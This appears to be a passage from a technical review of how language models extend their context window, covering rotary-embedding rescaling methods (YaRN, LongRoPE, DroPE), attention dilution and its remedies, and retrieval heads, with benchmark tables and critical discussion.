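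Developers still choose the base by experiment. *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024) extended Llama 3 from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. The NTK formula gave a base of 4 million, but 8 million worked better. Avoiding unseen angles entirely would have taken a base of more than 20 million, so further training evidently makes some unseen angles tolerable. For a further extension to 512,000 tokens, 128 million worked better than the formula's 64 million. However, *Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context* (2026) found a moderate increase sufficient for models that also process images.

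YaRN, short for "Yet another RoPE extensioN", treats pairs differently according to r, the number of turns each makes within the training length. It leaves pairs with r above 32 unchanged, divides the frequency of pairs with r below 1 by s, and blends the two for pairs in between:

new frequency = (1 − γ) × ω/s + γ × ω, with γ = (r − 1)/31

In the example, pairs 0 to 25 keep their frequency, pairs 50 to 63 turn 16 times more slowly, and pairs 26 to 49 get a blend of the original and slowed frequencies. The next table gives the factor by which each method slows five of the pairs.

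| Pair | Turns in 8,192 tokens | Position interpolation | NTK-aware | Base of 500,000 | YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,304 | 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 130 | 16 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1 |
| 32 | 13 | 16 | 4.1 | 7.1 | 2.3 |
| 48 | 1.3 | 16 | 8.3 | 18.8 | 14.0 |
| 63 | 0.15 | 16 | 16 | 47.0 | 16 |

YaRN also raises the attention scores, because a longer text has more tokens competing for weight. It multiplies both the query and the key by

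0.1 × ln s + 1

which is 1.277 for s = 16. The score is a product of the two, so it grows by the square of this number, 1.63, as *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (2026) spells out. If a relevant token scores 4 points higher than an irrelevant one, the gap becomes 6.5 points, and the relevant token gets about 680 times the other's weight instead of 55 times. *Extending LLMs' Context Window with 100 Samples* (2024) explains the benefit by the lower entropy of the attention weights, meaning that the head spreads them less evenly.

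The limits of 1 and 32 and the constant 0.1 come from experiments on LLaMA models, so other models may need different values. YaRN also reduces performance on short texts if the software applies the same scaling factor at every length. In the LLaMA 7B comparison, MMLU fell to 30.0 with YaRN and to 32.7 with YaRN's frequencies but no change to the attention scores, though YaRN did better on two of the other three benchmarks. Dynamic scaling addresses the problem with short texts by setting s according to the current text length, so a short prompt gets the original rotation. The software then has to store keys before rotating them, because each change in s changes the rotation of every earlier token.

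LongRoPE, which Ding and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives every pair its own divisor:

new frequency of pair n = ω_n / λ_n

LongRoPE chooses the numbers λ_n by an evolutionary search, which tries many combinations and keeps those that work best. *Rethinking RoPE Scaling in Quantized LLM* (2025) notes that the search is done only once. A new model or target length requires a new search, however, and there is no simple formula for λ_n. According to *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* (2025), LongRoPE reached a context length of two million tokens after training on texts of 256,000 tokens.

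All five methods apply the same change to every head, although some heads rely on fast pairs and others on slow ones. *AdaRoPE* (2026) learns separate frequencies and score factors for each head. It extended models from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens by training only these numbers, on as few as 100 samples, and the extended models did significantly better on long-context tasks than models extended with YaRN.

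### When stretching distances makes sense

Rescaling treats a long text as a stretched version of a short one. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (ICML 2026) explains when this is justified. A pair of dimensions rotating at frequency ω can order distances only up to half a turn, or π/ω tokens, because its cosine then starts to repeat earlier values. Faster pairs separate nearby tokens better, so if all the relevant information lies within W tokens, the most useful frequency is π/W, the fastest that still covers this range.

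In the paper's controlled experiment, small models were trained on sequences made of blocks, with block lengths from 32 to 2,048 tokens. The tokens in each block shared a hidden value. The average frequency the models used was about 3.02 divided by the block length, close to the predicted π divided by the block length.

The argument for rescaling follows from the same measure. The usefulness of a pair is the average of

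1 − cos(ωr)

over the relevant distances r. If a text s times longer has relevant distances that are all s times longer, dividing ω by s leaves every term unchanged, and the pair is exactly as useful as before. If relevant distances stay the same, the pair only loses precision.

The paper demonstrates both cases with a small model trained on sequences of eight pairs of symbols, where the answer was always the pair just past the middle. That pair was also always the same number of tokens back, so the training data fit both a rule of finding the middle and a rule of looking back a fixed distance. On sequences of 16 pairs, the unmodified model still attended at the old distance, but with position interpolation it attended towards the middle. Interpolation therefore helps if the task is to find the middle and hurts if the task is to look back a fixed distance.

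Arithmetic is a more practical example. A longer list contains more sums, but the digits in each sum are as close together as before. Without interpolation, Llama 2 7B solved such sums well up to its training length of 4,096 tokens and failed beyond it. Position interpolation let it solve some sums at longer lengths but lowered its accuracy overall, including on short lists.

Ordinary language seems closer to the favourable case. The paper measured how much information tokens carry about each other at different distances, and found similar curves for tokenizers with different vocabulary sizes and therefore different average token lengths. This is limited evidence for a factor of 16, since a larger vocabulary makes tokens only modestly longer.

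Real documents probably contain some dependencies that span a fixed distance and others that grow with the length of the text. An adjective stays next to its noun in a book of any length, while a reference to an earlier chapter may reach back further in a longer book. This would explain why YaRN usually does better than position interpolation, since it rescales only the slowly rotating pairs and leaves the fast ones unchanged.

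### Low perplexity without long-range use

An extended model can have low perplexity on long texts without using most of the text. The next token usually depends mainly on what came just before it, so a model that uses only the last few thousand tokens can still predict well.

In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) compared YaRN with cropping, which keeps only the most recent text, up to the training length. On inputs up to twice the training length, both methods kept perplexity steady but failed to retrieve facts from the part that cropping removes. They applied YaRN without training the model on long texts. They attribute YaRN's failure to the slowly rotating pairs of dimensions, which heads use to match content. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, YaRN hardly changed the attention weights of a head that attends by position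 but shifted those of a head that attends by content.

However, YaRN without further training is not always equivalent to cropping. Wertheimer and colleagues' models kept most of their RULER score at four times the training length. In another experiment by Gelberg and colleagues, YaRN raised the needle-test score of SmolLM, a small open model, from 0 to 48%. Models therefore seem to differ in how much of the extended window they can use before long-context training.

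Two models can have nearly the same perplexity even when one uses distant text much better than the other. Xiong and colleagues found that Llama 2 with its original rotary base couldn't use information more than 4,000 to 6,000 tokens back, even after extensive training on longer texts. It failed when they asked it for the first sentence of a longer input. Yet its perplexity on book passages of 32,768 tokens was 6.55, compared with 6.32 for a larger base.

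In the arithmetic test, position interpolation lowered overall perplexity on long inputs, but perplexity on the answer digits was about 16 at 16,000 tokens, worse than the 10 that guessing evenly among the ten digits would give. High perplexity is still a useful warning. In experiments by Peng and colleagues, a Llama 2 7B model extended by a factor of 16 had a perplexity of 2.42 at 65,536 tokens and above 10 at 131,072, well outside its intended window.

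### Training on long texts, and on short ones

Extending a model's context takes far fewer training steps if the rotary angles are changed first. Chen and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B on longer texts for 10,000 steps without rescaling, and its effective context grew only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens. With position interpolation, 1,000 steps were enough for good perplexity at 32,768 tokens. Peng and colleagues used YaRN to extend Llama 2 to 64,000 tokens in 400 steps. They then set the scale factor s to 32 and trained for 200 more steps on texts of at most 64,000 tokens. The resulting 7B model had a perplexity of 2.37 at 131,072 tokens.

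Recent developers train far longer, presumably because low perplexity is no longer the goal. Mo and colleagues list these amounts for the long-context stage:

| Model | Training tokens | Text length |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 120 billion | 32,000, then 128,000 |
| Apple Foundation Model | 100 billion | 32,000 |
| SmolLM2 | 75 billion | 8,000 |

Llama 3 405B used 800 billion tokens for its long-context training stage. Most such stages mix long documents with shorter ones to preserve performance on ordinary tasks. In SmolLM2's, only 40% of the data came from long documents. Xiong and colleagues found that the quality of the texts often mattered more than their length.

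*Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) found that models trained with ordinary YaRN lost accuracy on texts longer than those used in fine-tuning. Randomizing the position encoding reduced this drop, raising average scores from 59.3 to 72.7 in one comparison and from 38.2 to 43.8 in another.

The extra training may not need long documents. In *Short Data, Long Context*, Huber, Chang and colleagues (2026) used distillation, in which a smaller student model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger teacher. Their teacher was Llama 4 Scout, and their student had 1.1 billion parameters. The student first trained on 100 billion tokens in windows of 2,048 tokens, after which it scored zero on long-context tests. It then trained on 10 billion tokens in windows of 128,000, with its rotary base raised from 10,000 to 500,000.

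These long windows contained many unrelated short documents, half of them under about 470 words, and a mask prevented tokens from attending to other documents. The distilled student still did better on needle tests and RULER than a student trained on the same data to predict the actual next token. Keeping the rotary base at 10,000 gave worse results with both kinds of training.

Huber and colleagues think the teacher's probabilities carry information about position. They repeated one block of 2,048 tokens 64 times and found that its probabilities at the end of the block varied from copy to copy, although the most likely tokens stayed largely the same. This explanation is hard to reconcile with RoPE. If a token can attend only within its own document, moving the whole document changes no distance between tokens, so the attention scores should stay the same apart from rounding errors. In the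 repeated text, the differences could also come from attention to earlier copies, unless the mask also separated the copies.

A simpler possibility is that the student learns retrieval better from the teacher's probabilities, and the larger base lets it retrieve over longer distances. The data also contained some texts longer than the student's original window, since 1% of documents had more than about 5,000 words. Training without them would help settle the question. The result applies only to retrieval, which Huber and colleagues distinguish from reasoning over long texts.

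### Layers without rotation

A layer that doesn't rotate its queries and keys produces no unfamiliar angles at longer contexts. The causal mask still gives it some information about position, but models without any position encoding train more slowly. Gelberg and colleagues consider the extreme case of a text that repeats one token. Without position encoding, every head attends evenly to all tokens, and the training signal for the query and key matrices is exactly zero. Real training starts close to this case because the initial token vectors are small and nearly alike. From the first training step, RoPE makes attention scores vary with the distance between tokens.

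*Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?* (2026) found that rotating as little as 10% of the dimensions could match full RoPE, depending on the architecture and text length. Rotating none of them slowed training and sometimes caused sudden jumps in the loss.

Other designs combine layers that use RoPE with layers that have no position encoding. In the version by Yang, Venkitesh and colleagues, the RoPE layers attend only to a sliding window of nearby tokens, so the distances they encode never exceed the trained range, while the other layers attend to the whole text. Llama 4 Scout also alternates layers with and without RoPE.

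Gelberg and colleagues instead remove the rotation from every layer after most of the training. Their method, DroPE, then continues training at the original text length until the model adapts, a step they call recalibration. They first tested it on models with half a billion parameters, each trained on 16 billion tokens. The DroPE model used RoPE for the first 14 billion tokens and no position encoding for the last 2 billion. By the end, it had the same perplexity within the training length as the model that kept RoPE.

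They then asked the models to retrieve facts from texts twice the training length, with 500 trials per task. The table gives the models' success rates, as percentages, at finding facts for several keys, finding facts for one specified key, and finding all the facts listed under one key.

| Model | Several keys | One specified key | All facts for one key |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE, unmodified | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
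| RoPE with position interpolation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RoPE with NTK-aware scaling | 21.1 | 19.4 | 16.5 |
| RoPE with YaRN | 17.8 | 0.5 | 14.6 |
| No position encoding from the start | 9.2 | 36.2 | 21.4 |
| Mixed layers with a sliding window | 5.2 | 25.6 | 20.6 |
| DroPE | 28.0 | 41.6 | 23.3 |

This is a fair comparison of training cost, and DroPE did best on every task, although it still failed more than half the time.

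The method also worked on released models. A SmolLM model with 360 million parameters recovered over 95% of its original performance on standard benchmarks after fewer than 5 billion tokens of recalibration. It scored 75% on a needle-in-a-haystack test, compared with 48% using YaRN. After recalibration on 20 billion tokens, Llama 2 7B averaged 26.1 on three long-text tasks, compared with 21.9 using NTK-aware scaling and 19.1 using YaRN.

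In these later tests, the DroPE models trained on billions of extra tokens while the models with rescaled rotation had no additional training, so some of the difference could come from that training. DroPE looks like a good option for developers who can't train on long texts, but the tests don't show that it beats the usual combination of rescaling and long-context training.

Gelberg and colleagues also argue that rescaling must fail without long-context training, because keeping the slow pairs within familiar angles inevitably changes how heads match content at long distances. They are right about the change, but it doesn't prove that rescaling must fail. Removing the rotation also changes the scores, and the model adapts to this during recalibration.

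### Recipes in current open models

JetBrains' Mellum 2 was also extended from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) applies YaRN only to the layers that attend to the whole text, and leaves the sliding-window layers unchanged because they never handle long distances. At 64,000 tokens, this version scored 0.64 on RULER, compared with 0.52 for a larger rotary base in all layers and 0.33 for the original base. The first two versions differ in both method and choice of layers, so the comparison doesn't show which helped more. Google's Gemma 3 introduced the approach of changing only the layers that attend to the whole text, using position interpolation, and OLMo 3 later adopted this approach.

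AMD extended Instella-MoE's context from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens using both YaRN and a rotary base of 8 million (*Instella-MoE Technical Report*, 2026). The developers first trained the model on varied long documents, then changed the data mixture to recover skills in mathematics, code and reasoning that can decline during the first stage.

*SpectralShift* (2026) directly increases the rotary base in a model that combines softmax attention with a form of linear attention. It sets the base to 1 million for a 32,000-token context and 10 million for a 64,000-token context. For the 32,000-token context, about a third of the training text came from sequences longer than 8,000 tokens.

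## How attention spreads thinner as the context grows

A model can lose accuracy on longer texts even when every rotary angle occurred in training. One cause is attention dilution, where relevant tokens lose attention weight as competing tokens accumulate. Each new token adds a positive term to the softmax denominator, which lowers every existing token's weight even if no score changes.

### One relevant token among many

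Suppose a relevant token scores Δ points above N irrelevant tokens that all have the same score. Its attention weight is

e^Δ / (e^Δ + N)

and the gap needed for a given weight w is

Δ = ln N + ln(w / (1 − w))

The gap has to grow with the logarithm of N to keep the attention weight constant. Every tenfold increase in the number of irrelevant tokens requires the gap to be 2.3 points larger.

| Irrelevant tokens | Weight with a gap of 10 | Gap needed for a weight of 0.5 | Gap needed for a weight of 0.9 |
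|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 6.9 | 9.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 9.2 | 11.4 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 13.8 | 16.0 |

A small weight on a relevant token does more harm when the other tokens' value vectors point in similar directions. If a million value vectors pointed in random directions, they would mostly cancel. Their average would be about a thousandth as long as a single vector, so a relevant token with a weight of 0.02 would still dominate the head's output. If the vectors share a direction, they don't cancel, and the output comes mostly from irrelevant tokens.

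Attention sinks and learned sink terms lose weight in the same way if their scores stay fixed. A sink that scores 12 points above the irrelevant tokens takes 99% of the weight when there are 1,000 of them and 14% when there are a million. Rizwan and colleagues argue that a sink taking half of a head's attention does more harm at a million tokens than at 4,000, but a sink with a fixed score wouldn't take half at both lengths.

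Real scores are never all equal. Park, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *SHARPDRAFT*, give a formula that holds for any set of scores:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = F − ln(C / k)

Here p is the total attention weight of the k highest-scoring tokens, and C is the number of other tokens. F, the contrast between the two groups, is the logarithm of the average e^score in the top group minus the logarithm of the average e^score in the rest. If F stays the same, doubling C halves the odds p/(1 − p). Any further change in the odds comes from a change in F.

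### Dilution, failed search and lost position

*Make Each Token Count* (2026) measures dilution as the share of a head's attention that goes to irrelevant tokens. That share can also be large for other reasons, which need different remedies.

Attention can fail when an irrelevant token scores higher than the relevant one. Sharpening the attention then moves more weight to the wrong token. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) treats this as a separate cause of failure from the gradual growth of the softmax denominator. Both are more likely in longer texts, because each extra token adds to the denominator and might score very high.

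A relevant token can have the highest score in the context and still contribute little to an attention head's output. For example, suppose the scores of irrelevant tokens follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, and the relevant token scores 10 points above their mean. Among a million irrelevant tokens, the relevant one still ranks first about 75% of the time, but its attention weight is only about 0.003.

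Losing position information is a separate problem, which can occur even when few tokens compete for attention. If two distant positions give nearly the same rotary contribution, a head that must attend to the first of two identical words can't distinguish it from the second. A model can also retrieve the right passage and still fail to solve the task with it.

Rizwan and colleagues also describe dilution across layers. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so an early layer's output becomes a smaller part of the input to later layers. This happens at any text length, but they expect it to matter more in long texts because distant information usually enters the stream in early layers.

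### Why the weights must eventually spread

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that dilution is unavoidable if the scores are bounded. Let δ be the difference between a head's highest and lowest score. With n tokens, every attention weight then lies between

e^(−δ) / n and e^δ / n

If δ stays below some constant as n grows, all the weights shrink towards zero in proportion to 1/n.

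They then show that the scores of an ordinary transformer are bounded. The vocabulary is finite, so the initial token vectors lie in a bounded region. Feed-forward blocks are continuous functions, which map such a region to another bounded region, and attention only averages values, so its output stays within the region they span. Queries and keys therefore have a maximum length that doesn't depend on the number of tokens. Rotary encoding doesn't change this maximum, because rotating a vector preserves its length. The proof also assumes that every head attends to the whole text through a softmax whose temperature (a number that divides the scores) is fixed and above zero.

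The theorem doesn't give the context length at which the weights become too small. Veličković and colleagues measured the spread, δ, in two Gemma models reading about 4,000 tokens of code. The average was 5.69 in Gemma 2B and 5.82 in Gemma 7B. A head with a spread of 5.69 can give a single token at most 7% of its attention at that length, and at most 0.03% at a million tokens. But the widest spread in Gemma 2B was 14.78, which still allows 72% at a million tokens, and the widest in Gemma 7B was 32.74, which sets no practical limit. Training on longer texts could also widen the spread, though this would require larger query and key matrices. Some heads could therefore be sharp at a million tokens, even though no head of this kind can stay sharp at every length.

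Veličković and colleagues also trained a model with a single attention head to find the largest item in a set and report one of its features. It was trained on sets of at most 16 items. Accuracy was 98.6% with 16 items, 70.1% with 512 and 12.4% with 16,384. Some of this drop probably comes from failing to identify the largest item, because the largest items in a bigger set tend to be closer in value. Lowering the temperature when attention was spread out raised accuracy only slightly, from 53.8% to 57.7% at 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% at 16,384.

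### Scores that grow with the context

If the required gap grows with the logarithm of the context length, a model can multiply all its scores by that logarithm. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, replaces e in the softmax with a power of the number of tokens n:

weight of token i = n^(s·x_i) / Σ n^(s·x_j)

Here x_i is the attention score and s is a number that each head learns. This is the same as multiplying every score by s ln n before an ordinary softmax. With one relevant token and N irrelevant ones, the weight becomes roughly

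1 / (1 + N^(1 − sΔ))

which approaches one as N grows if Δ is above 1/s, and zero if Δ is below it. With s = 0.43, a gap of 2.3 points is the dividing line. A gap of 5 gives the relevant token over 99.9% of the weight among 1,000 tokens, compared with 13% under the ordinary softmax.

Nakanishi arrived at this form by letting a model with 162 million parameters learn a separate multiplier for every context length up to 1,024 tokens. The learned multipliers closely followed a logarithmic curve. He then trained models with different versions of the softmax and tested whether they could recall a seven-digit number from a longer text. The model with Scalable-Softmax still recalled it reasonably well at about ten times its training length, whereas the ordinary model failed beyond short contexts. At 8,000 tokens, even the head in the ordinary model that attended most to the number gave it almost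 no weight. Switching to Scalable-Softmax late in training or after it recovered only part of the benefit.

In these tests, Nakanishi also raised the rotary base from 10,000 to 500,000 without further training, so the results don't isolate the effect of dilution. The change hurt the ordinary model even on short texts, so part of Scalable-Softmax's advantage may be that it works better with altered rotation.

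Park and colleagues applied a similar correction to already trained models without changing the rotation. They worked with speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and a larger model checks them all at once. As the text grew, three kinds of draft model put less attention on their 32 highest-scoring tokens, and the larger model accepted fewer proposals. The researchers multiplied the draft model's queries by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens, up to a limit of 1.65. With Qwen3-8B and a draft model trained on at most 3,072 tokens, this raised the average speed-up over ordinary generation from 1.49 to 2.68 times. The gains with two other draft models were much smaller (2.92 to 3.19 and 2.58 to 2.73). Park and colleagues point out that content and positions also change as a text grows, so the drop in attention alone doesn't show that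 the number of tokens is the cause.

### Giving irrelevant tokens no weight at all

The softmax gives every token a positive weight, however low its score. Entmax, which Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, apply to long texts, sets low weights to exactly zero:

weight of token i = max(0, (α − 1)x_i − τ)^(1/(α − 1))

The threshold τ makes the weights sum to one, and α is a constant above 1 that controls how many weights become zero. As α approaches 1, entmax turns into the softmax. In the example where all irrelevant tokens have the same score, a relevant token gets all the weight once its score exceeds theirs by 1/(α − 1), however many irrelevant tokens there are. For α = 1.5, that is 2 points.

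Dilution can still occur if the number of tokens above the threshold grows with the text. A moderately relevant token can also drop to a weight of exactly zero, because the highest of a set of randomly distributed scores rises as more tokens arrive, and the threshold rises with it. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore let each head multiply its scores by δ + β(log n)^γ, where δ, β and γ are learned and γ can be negative, so that the head can sharpen or soften its attention as the text grows. On a synthetic task of recalling values by their keys, a model trained on 64 tokens was 95.3% accurate at 65,000 tokens. The model used position encodings without rotation, which helped every method they compared.

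### Why the published scaling laws disagree

Researchers have proposed very different rates at which the multiplier on the scores should grow with the context length n. Analyses that assume normally distributed scores arrive at √(log n). Scalable-Softmax uses log n, and YaRN's squared factor grows as (log n)². *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* derives all three rates from one quantity, N(t), which is the number of tokens whose score lies within t points of the highest. The critical multiplier is

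Λ = the largest value of ln N(t) / t over all t above zero

If the multiplier becomes very small compared with Λ as the text grows, the highest weight stays close to the second highest. If it becomes very large compared with Λ, nearly all the weight goes to one token.

Each published law is right for a particular distribution of scores. If one token scores Δ points above all the others, N(t) jumps from 1 to n at t = Δ, so Λ is ln n / Δ, as in the simple derivation. Λ then grows as log n if Δ is constant, and as (log n)² if Δ shrinks in proportion to 1/log n. For normally distributed scores, Λ grows only as √(log n), because the highest score moves away from the bulk as tokens are added.

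Two experiments support this. In the first, Qwen-7B-Chat, which was trained on 8,192-token sequences, had the lowest perplexity when the exponent of log n was 2.5 at 16,384 tokens and 2.0 at 32,768. Exponents estimated from its attention scores alone were about 2.3 and 1.75. The second experiment repeated Nakanishi's with a 124-million-parameter GPT model. The learned multipliers fitted exponents between 0.35 and 0.46, while exponents estimated from the attention scores were between 0.52 and 0.69. Both ranges are well below the exponent of 1 that Nakanishi chose.

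The exponents are less precise than they look, since logarithms change slowly. Between 8,192 and 32,768 tokens, ln n rises by 15%, so an exponent of 1 multiplies the scores by 1.15 and an exponent of 2 by 1.33. The theory also doesn't predict the scores, so a developer has to measure them in each model. It describes how well the top-scoring tokens separate from the others, whether or not they are relevant.

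### A retriever with 10,000 documents in its context

In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied dilution in BlockSearch, a version of Qwen3 with about 0.6 billion parameters. The model reads a whole collection of documents, each with at most 300 tokens and a random four-digit code, and must output the code of the document that answers a query. They trained it on collections of 256 documents and tested it on collections of up to 10,000, or about a million tokens.

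Two design choices make the results easier to interpret. Documents can't attend to one another, and only the query and the answer attend to the whole collection. Position numbers restart at every document and the query is always at position 300, so larger collections don't introduce unfamiliar distances. Lost position information therefore can't explain a failure on larger collections.

The table shows how often each system's first answer was correct (Recall@1, in percent) on MS MARCO, a set of web search queries. The dense retriever, built from the same Qwen model, turns the query into one vector and each document into another, then compares them. Gemini-3-flash is a Google model that was not trained for this task.

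| Documents | BlockSearch | Dense retriever | Gemini-3-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.8 | 95.5 | 95.0 |
| 1,000 | 75.2 | 75.2 | 72.8 |
| 2,500 | 43.8 | 52.8 | 52.0 |
| 5,000 | 18.8 | 38.5 | 35.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 20.2 | 16.2 |

Gemini fell from 95.0 to 16.2 as the collection grew, which Gollapudi and colleagues present as a sign that the problem isn't specific to their model. The dense retriever fell almost as far, although it has no softmax over the collection that could dilute anything. The task itself gets much harder, because the number of near matches grows about 96-fold while the collection grows 20-fold. The smallest collection contains the 400 correct documents and only 100 others, while the full one contains 24 near matches for each of the 400 queries. An embedding model chose the near matches, which may make them especially hard for a dense retriever, but they could still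 account for most of Gemini's decline.

BlockSearch has an additional problem, since its accuracy falls to almost zero. The contrast is sharpest on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. With 10,000 documents, the dense retriever still answered 79.5% of the questions correctly, while BlockSearch answered 0.5%.

MSA-4B, a larger model trained for long contexts, was correct on 16.0% of MS MARCO queries with 10,000 documents, despite near-perfect scores on needle tests.

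### What changes inside the retriever

In BlockSearch, the first digit of the answer emerges in layer 19. Gollapudi and colleagues split the output of that layer's attention block into a part from the relevant document and a part from everything else. The table gives medians over 100 MS MARCO queries.

| Documents | Relevant document's share of the output | Size of the whole output |
|---|---|---|
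| 500 | 0.91 | 47.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 45.4 |
| 2,500 | 0.19 | 43.0 |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | 36.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 30.3 |

The output shrank by only 36%, so the irrelevant values did not cancel out, and what the block wrote came from the wrong documents. The median cosine similarity between outputs for different queries also rose from 0.47 to 0.90. The model still gave 78 different codes for 100 queries, so it was not falling back on one default answer.

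With 2,500 or more documents, BlockSearch gets most queries wrong, so these medians describe failed queries. Some of the fall in the relevant document's share must come from queries that the dense retriever would also fail. Measuring the share only on queries that the dense retriever answers correctly would better estimate the damage specific to attention.

The paper's current version contradicts itself on whether individual heads still find the relevant document as the context grows. According to the introduction, the model usually gives the relevant document the highest score even at a million tokens, and a row in the main results table puts the success rate at 100% for 10,000 MS MARCO documents. In the detailed analysis, however, the share of queries for which at least one head in layer 19 ranks the document first falls from 98% with 500 documents to 51% with 2,500, 33% with 5,000 and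 8% with 10,000. The lower figures are more credible because they agree with the paper's separate measurements of the scores. Dilution is therefore only part of the explanation, because the heads also get worse at finding the document.

An appendix gives enough data to estimate how much each problem contributes. In the six layer-19 heads that carry the retrieval signal, the relevant document's median attention weight fell from 0.823 to 0.0018. This divides its odds by about 2,800, or lowers its log-odds by 7.94. The 20-fold growth of the collection accounts for 3.00 of that drop (ln 20), and the other 4.94 comes from the relevant document's score falling relative to the others. Growth alone would have reduced the weight to about 0.19.

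The split is rough, though, because it counts all competing documents equally. If only near matches mattered, their 96-fold increase would account for 4.56 of the 7.94.

Dilution in earlier layers may itself cause the falling score. The relevant document's highest score dropped from 25.3 to 13.9. Each document attends only to itself, so its keys hardly change with the size of the collection. The drop must come mainly from the query vector, which contains information that earlier layers gathered from the whole collection. If those layers attend mostly to irrelevant text, layer 19 uses a worse query. Patching in the query vector from a small collection would test this.

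Gollapudi and colleagues repeated the analysis on a BlockSearch model built from SmolLM2-360M, and the relevant document's share of attention fell from 0.64 to zero. Both models are small and were trained only to output document codes. Outside researchers can't inspect Gemini's attention, so they can't tell from its decline whether the same thing happens inside it.

### Three remedies as tests of the diagnosis

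If dilution causes the collapse, a remedy should work only if it raises the relevant document's weight relative to the others. Gollapudi and colleagues tried a learned sink term in the denominator, the logarithmic scaling of Scalable-Softmax, and document routing. Routing uses the scores in layer 16 to pick 256 documents, and later layers attend only to those. The table gives Recall@1 on the largest collections (10,000 documents for MS MARCO and HotpotQA, and 8,607 for Natural Questions).

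| Model | MS MARCO | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlockSearch | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| With a learned sink | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| With logarithmic scaling | 16.5 | 30.3 | 56.8 |
| With document routing | 18.8 | 34.6 | 78.5 |
| With scaling and routing | 20.5 | 34.3 | 72.5 |
| Dense retriever | 20.2 | 39.6 | 79.5 |

The paper's text gives slightly different numbers for three of these entries: 17.8 for scaling on MS MARCO, 20.0 for the combination on MS MARCO, and 74.5 for the combination on HotpotQA. These differences affect only whether the combination narrowly beats the dense retriever on MS MARCO.

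The sink barely helped, which is consistent with the diagnosis, because a sink leaves the documents' relative weights unchanged. Gollapudi and colleagues switched it off during evaluation, so in these tests it could affect only what the model learned. Leaving it on during evaluation raised the MS MARCO result only from 2.5 to 2.8.

Routing almost closed the gap to the dense retriever on HotpotQA. It keeps the strongest competitors and removes thousands of weaker ones, so the weaker ones together must have caused most of the gap. On MS MARCO, the 256 documents it kept included the relevant one for 96% of queries. However, each training collection also had 256 documents, so routing may help simply because the later layers then process as many documents as they did in training.

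Logarithmic scaling is a useful complement because it leaves all 10,000 documents in place, and it still recovered most of the loss. It raised the median weight of the relevant document in the layer-19 retrieval heads about elevenfold, but only to 1.9%, because the scores of other documents rose even more. Five out of six MS MARCO queries still failed, so that median is again a poor guide to the successful ones.

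Dropping tokens from the key-value cache relies on the same principle as routing. *Make Each Token Count* shows that dropping tokens reduces dilution whenever it removes a larger share of the attention weight on irrelevant tokens than of the weight on useful ones.

None of the remedies makes retrieval independent of length. On LIMIT, a set of short biographies with questions such as who likes Joshua trees, the model with scaling and routing answered 50.1% of questions correctly with 46 documents, 20.2% with 5,000 and 13.5% with 10,000. On the largest collection, the dense retriever scored only 2.9%, scaling alone 1.3% and unmodified BlockSearch 0.1%. Removing competing documents therefore helped much more on this task than sharpening attention among all of them.

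## Retrieval heads that copy from the context

BlockSearch, which was trained only to find the right document, relies on a few heads in one layer to do so. General-purpose language models also seem to depend on a small share of their heads to bring distant text to the current position. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls these heads retrieval heads and gives a simple way to find them, which many later studies have used or adapted.

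### Scoring a head on one needle

The method uses a needle test in which the model answers by writing the needle out. At each step, a head counts as copying if the position with its highest attention weight lies inside the needle and holds the same token that the model is writing. If k is the set of tokens in the needle and g the set of tokens that the head copied, the head's retrieval score is

|g ∩ k| / |k|

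Suppose the needle is "Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower", each word is one token, and the model repeats the sentence correctly. An invented head might behave like this:

| Token the model writes | Where the head's weight is highest | Weight there | Copied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuki | "Yuki" in the needle | 0.41 | Yes |
| lives | First token of the text | 0.62 | No |
| next | "next" in the needle | 0.35 | Yes |
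| to | "to" in an unrelated sentence | 0.20 | No |
| the | "Eiffel" in the needle | 0.30 | No |
| Eiffel | "Eiffel" in the needle | 0.12 | Yes |
| Tower | "Tower" in the needle | 0.55 | Yes |

The head copied four of the seven tokens, so its score is 0.57. A token counts as copied only if it has the head's highest attention weight. At "Eiffel", a weight of 0.12 is enough because no other token has more. At "lives", the correct token could have a weight of 0.30 and still not count, because the attention sink has 0.62.

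Like attention weights in general, the score shows which tokens a head attends to but not what the head adds to the residual stream. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the score also misses heads that retrieve by meaning.

### A few percent of the heads

Wu and colleagues scored every head in eleven models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families. They ran about 600 trials per model, with 20 text lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens and ten needle positions at each length. A head counted as a retrieval head if its average score was above 0.1.

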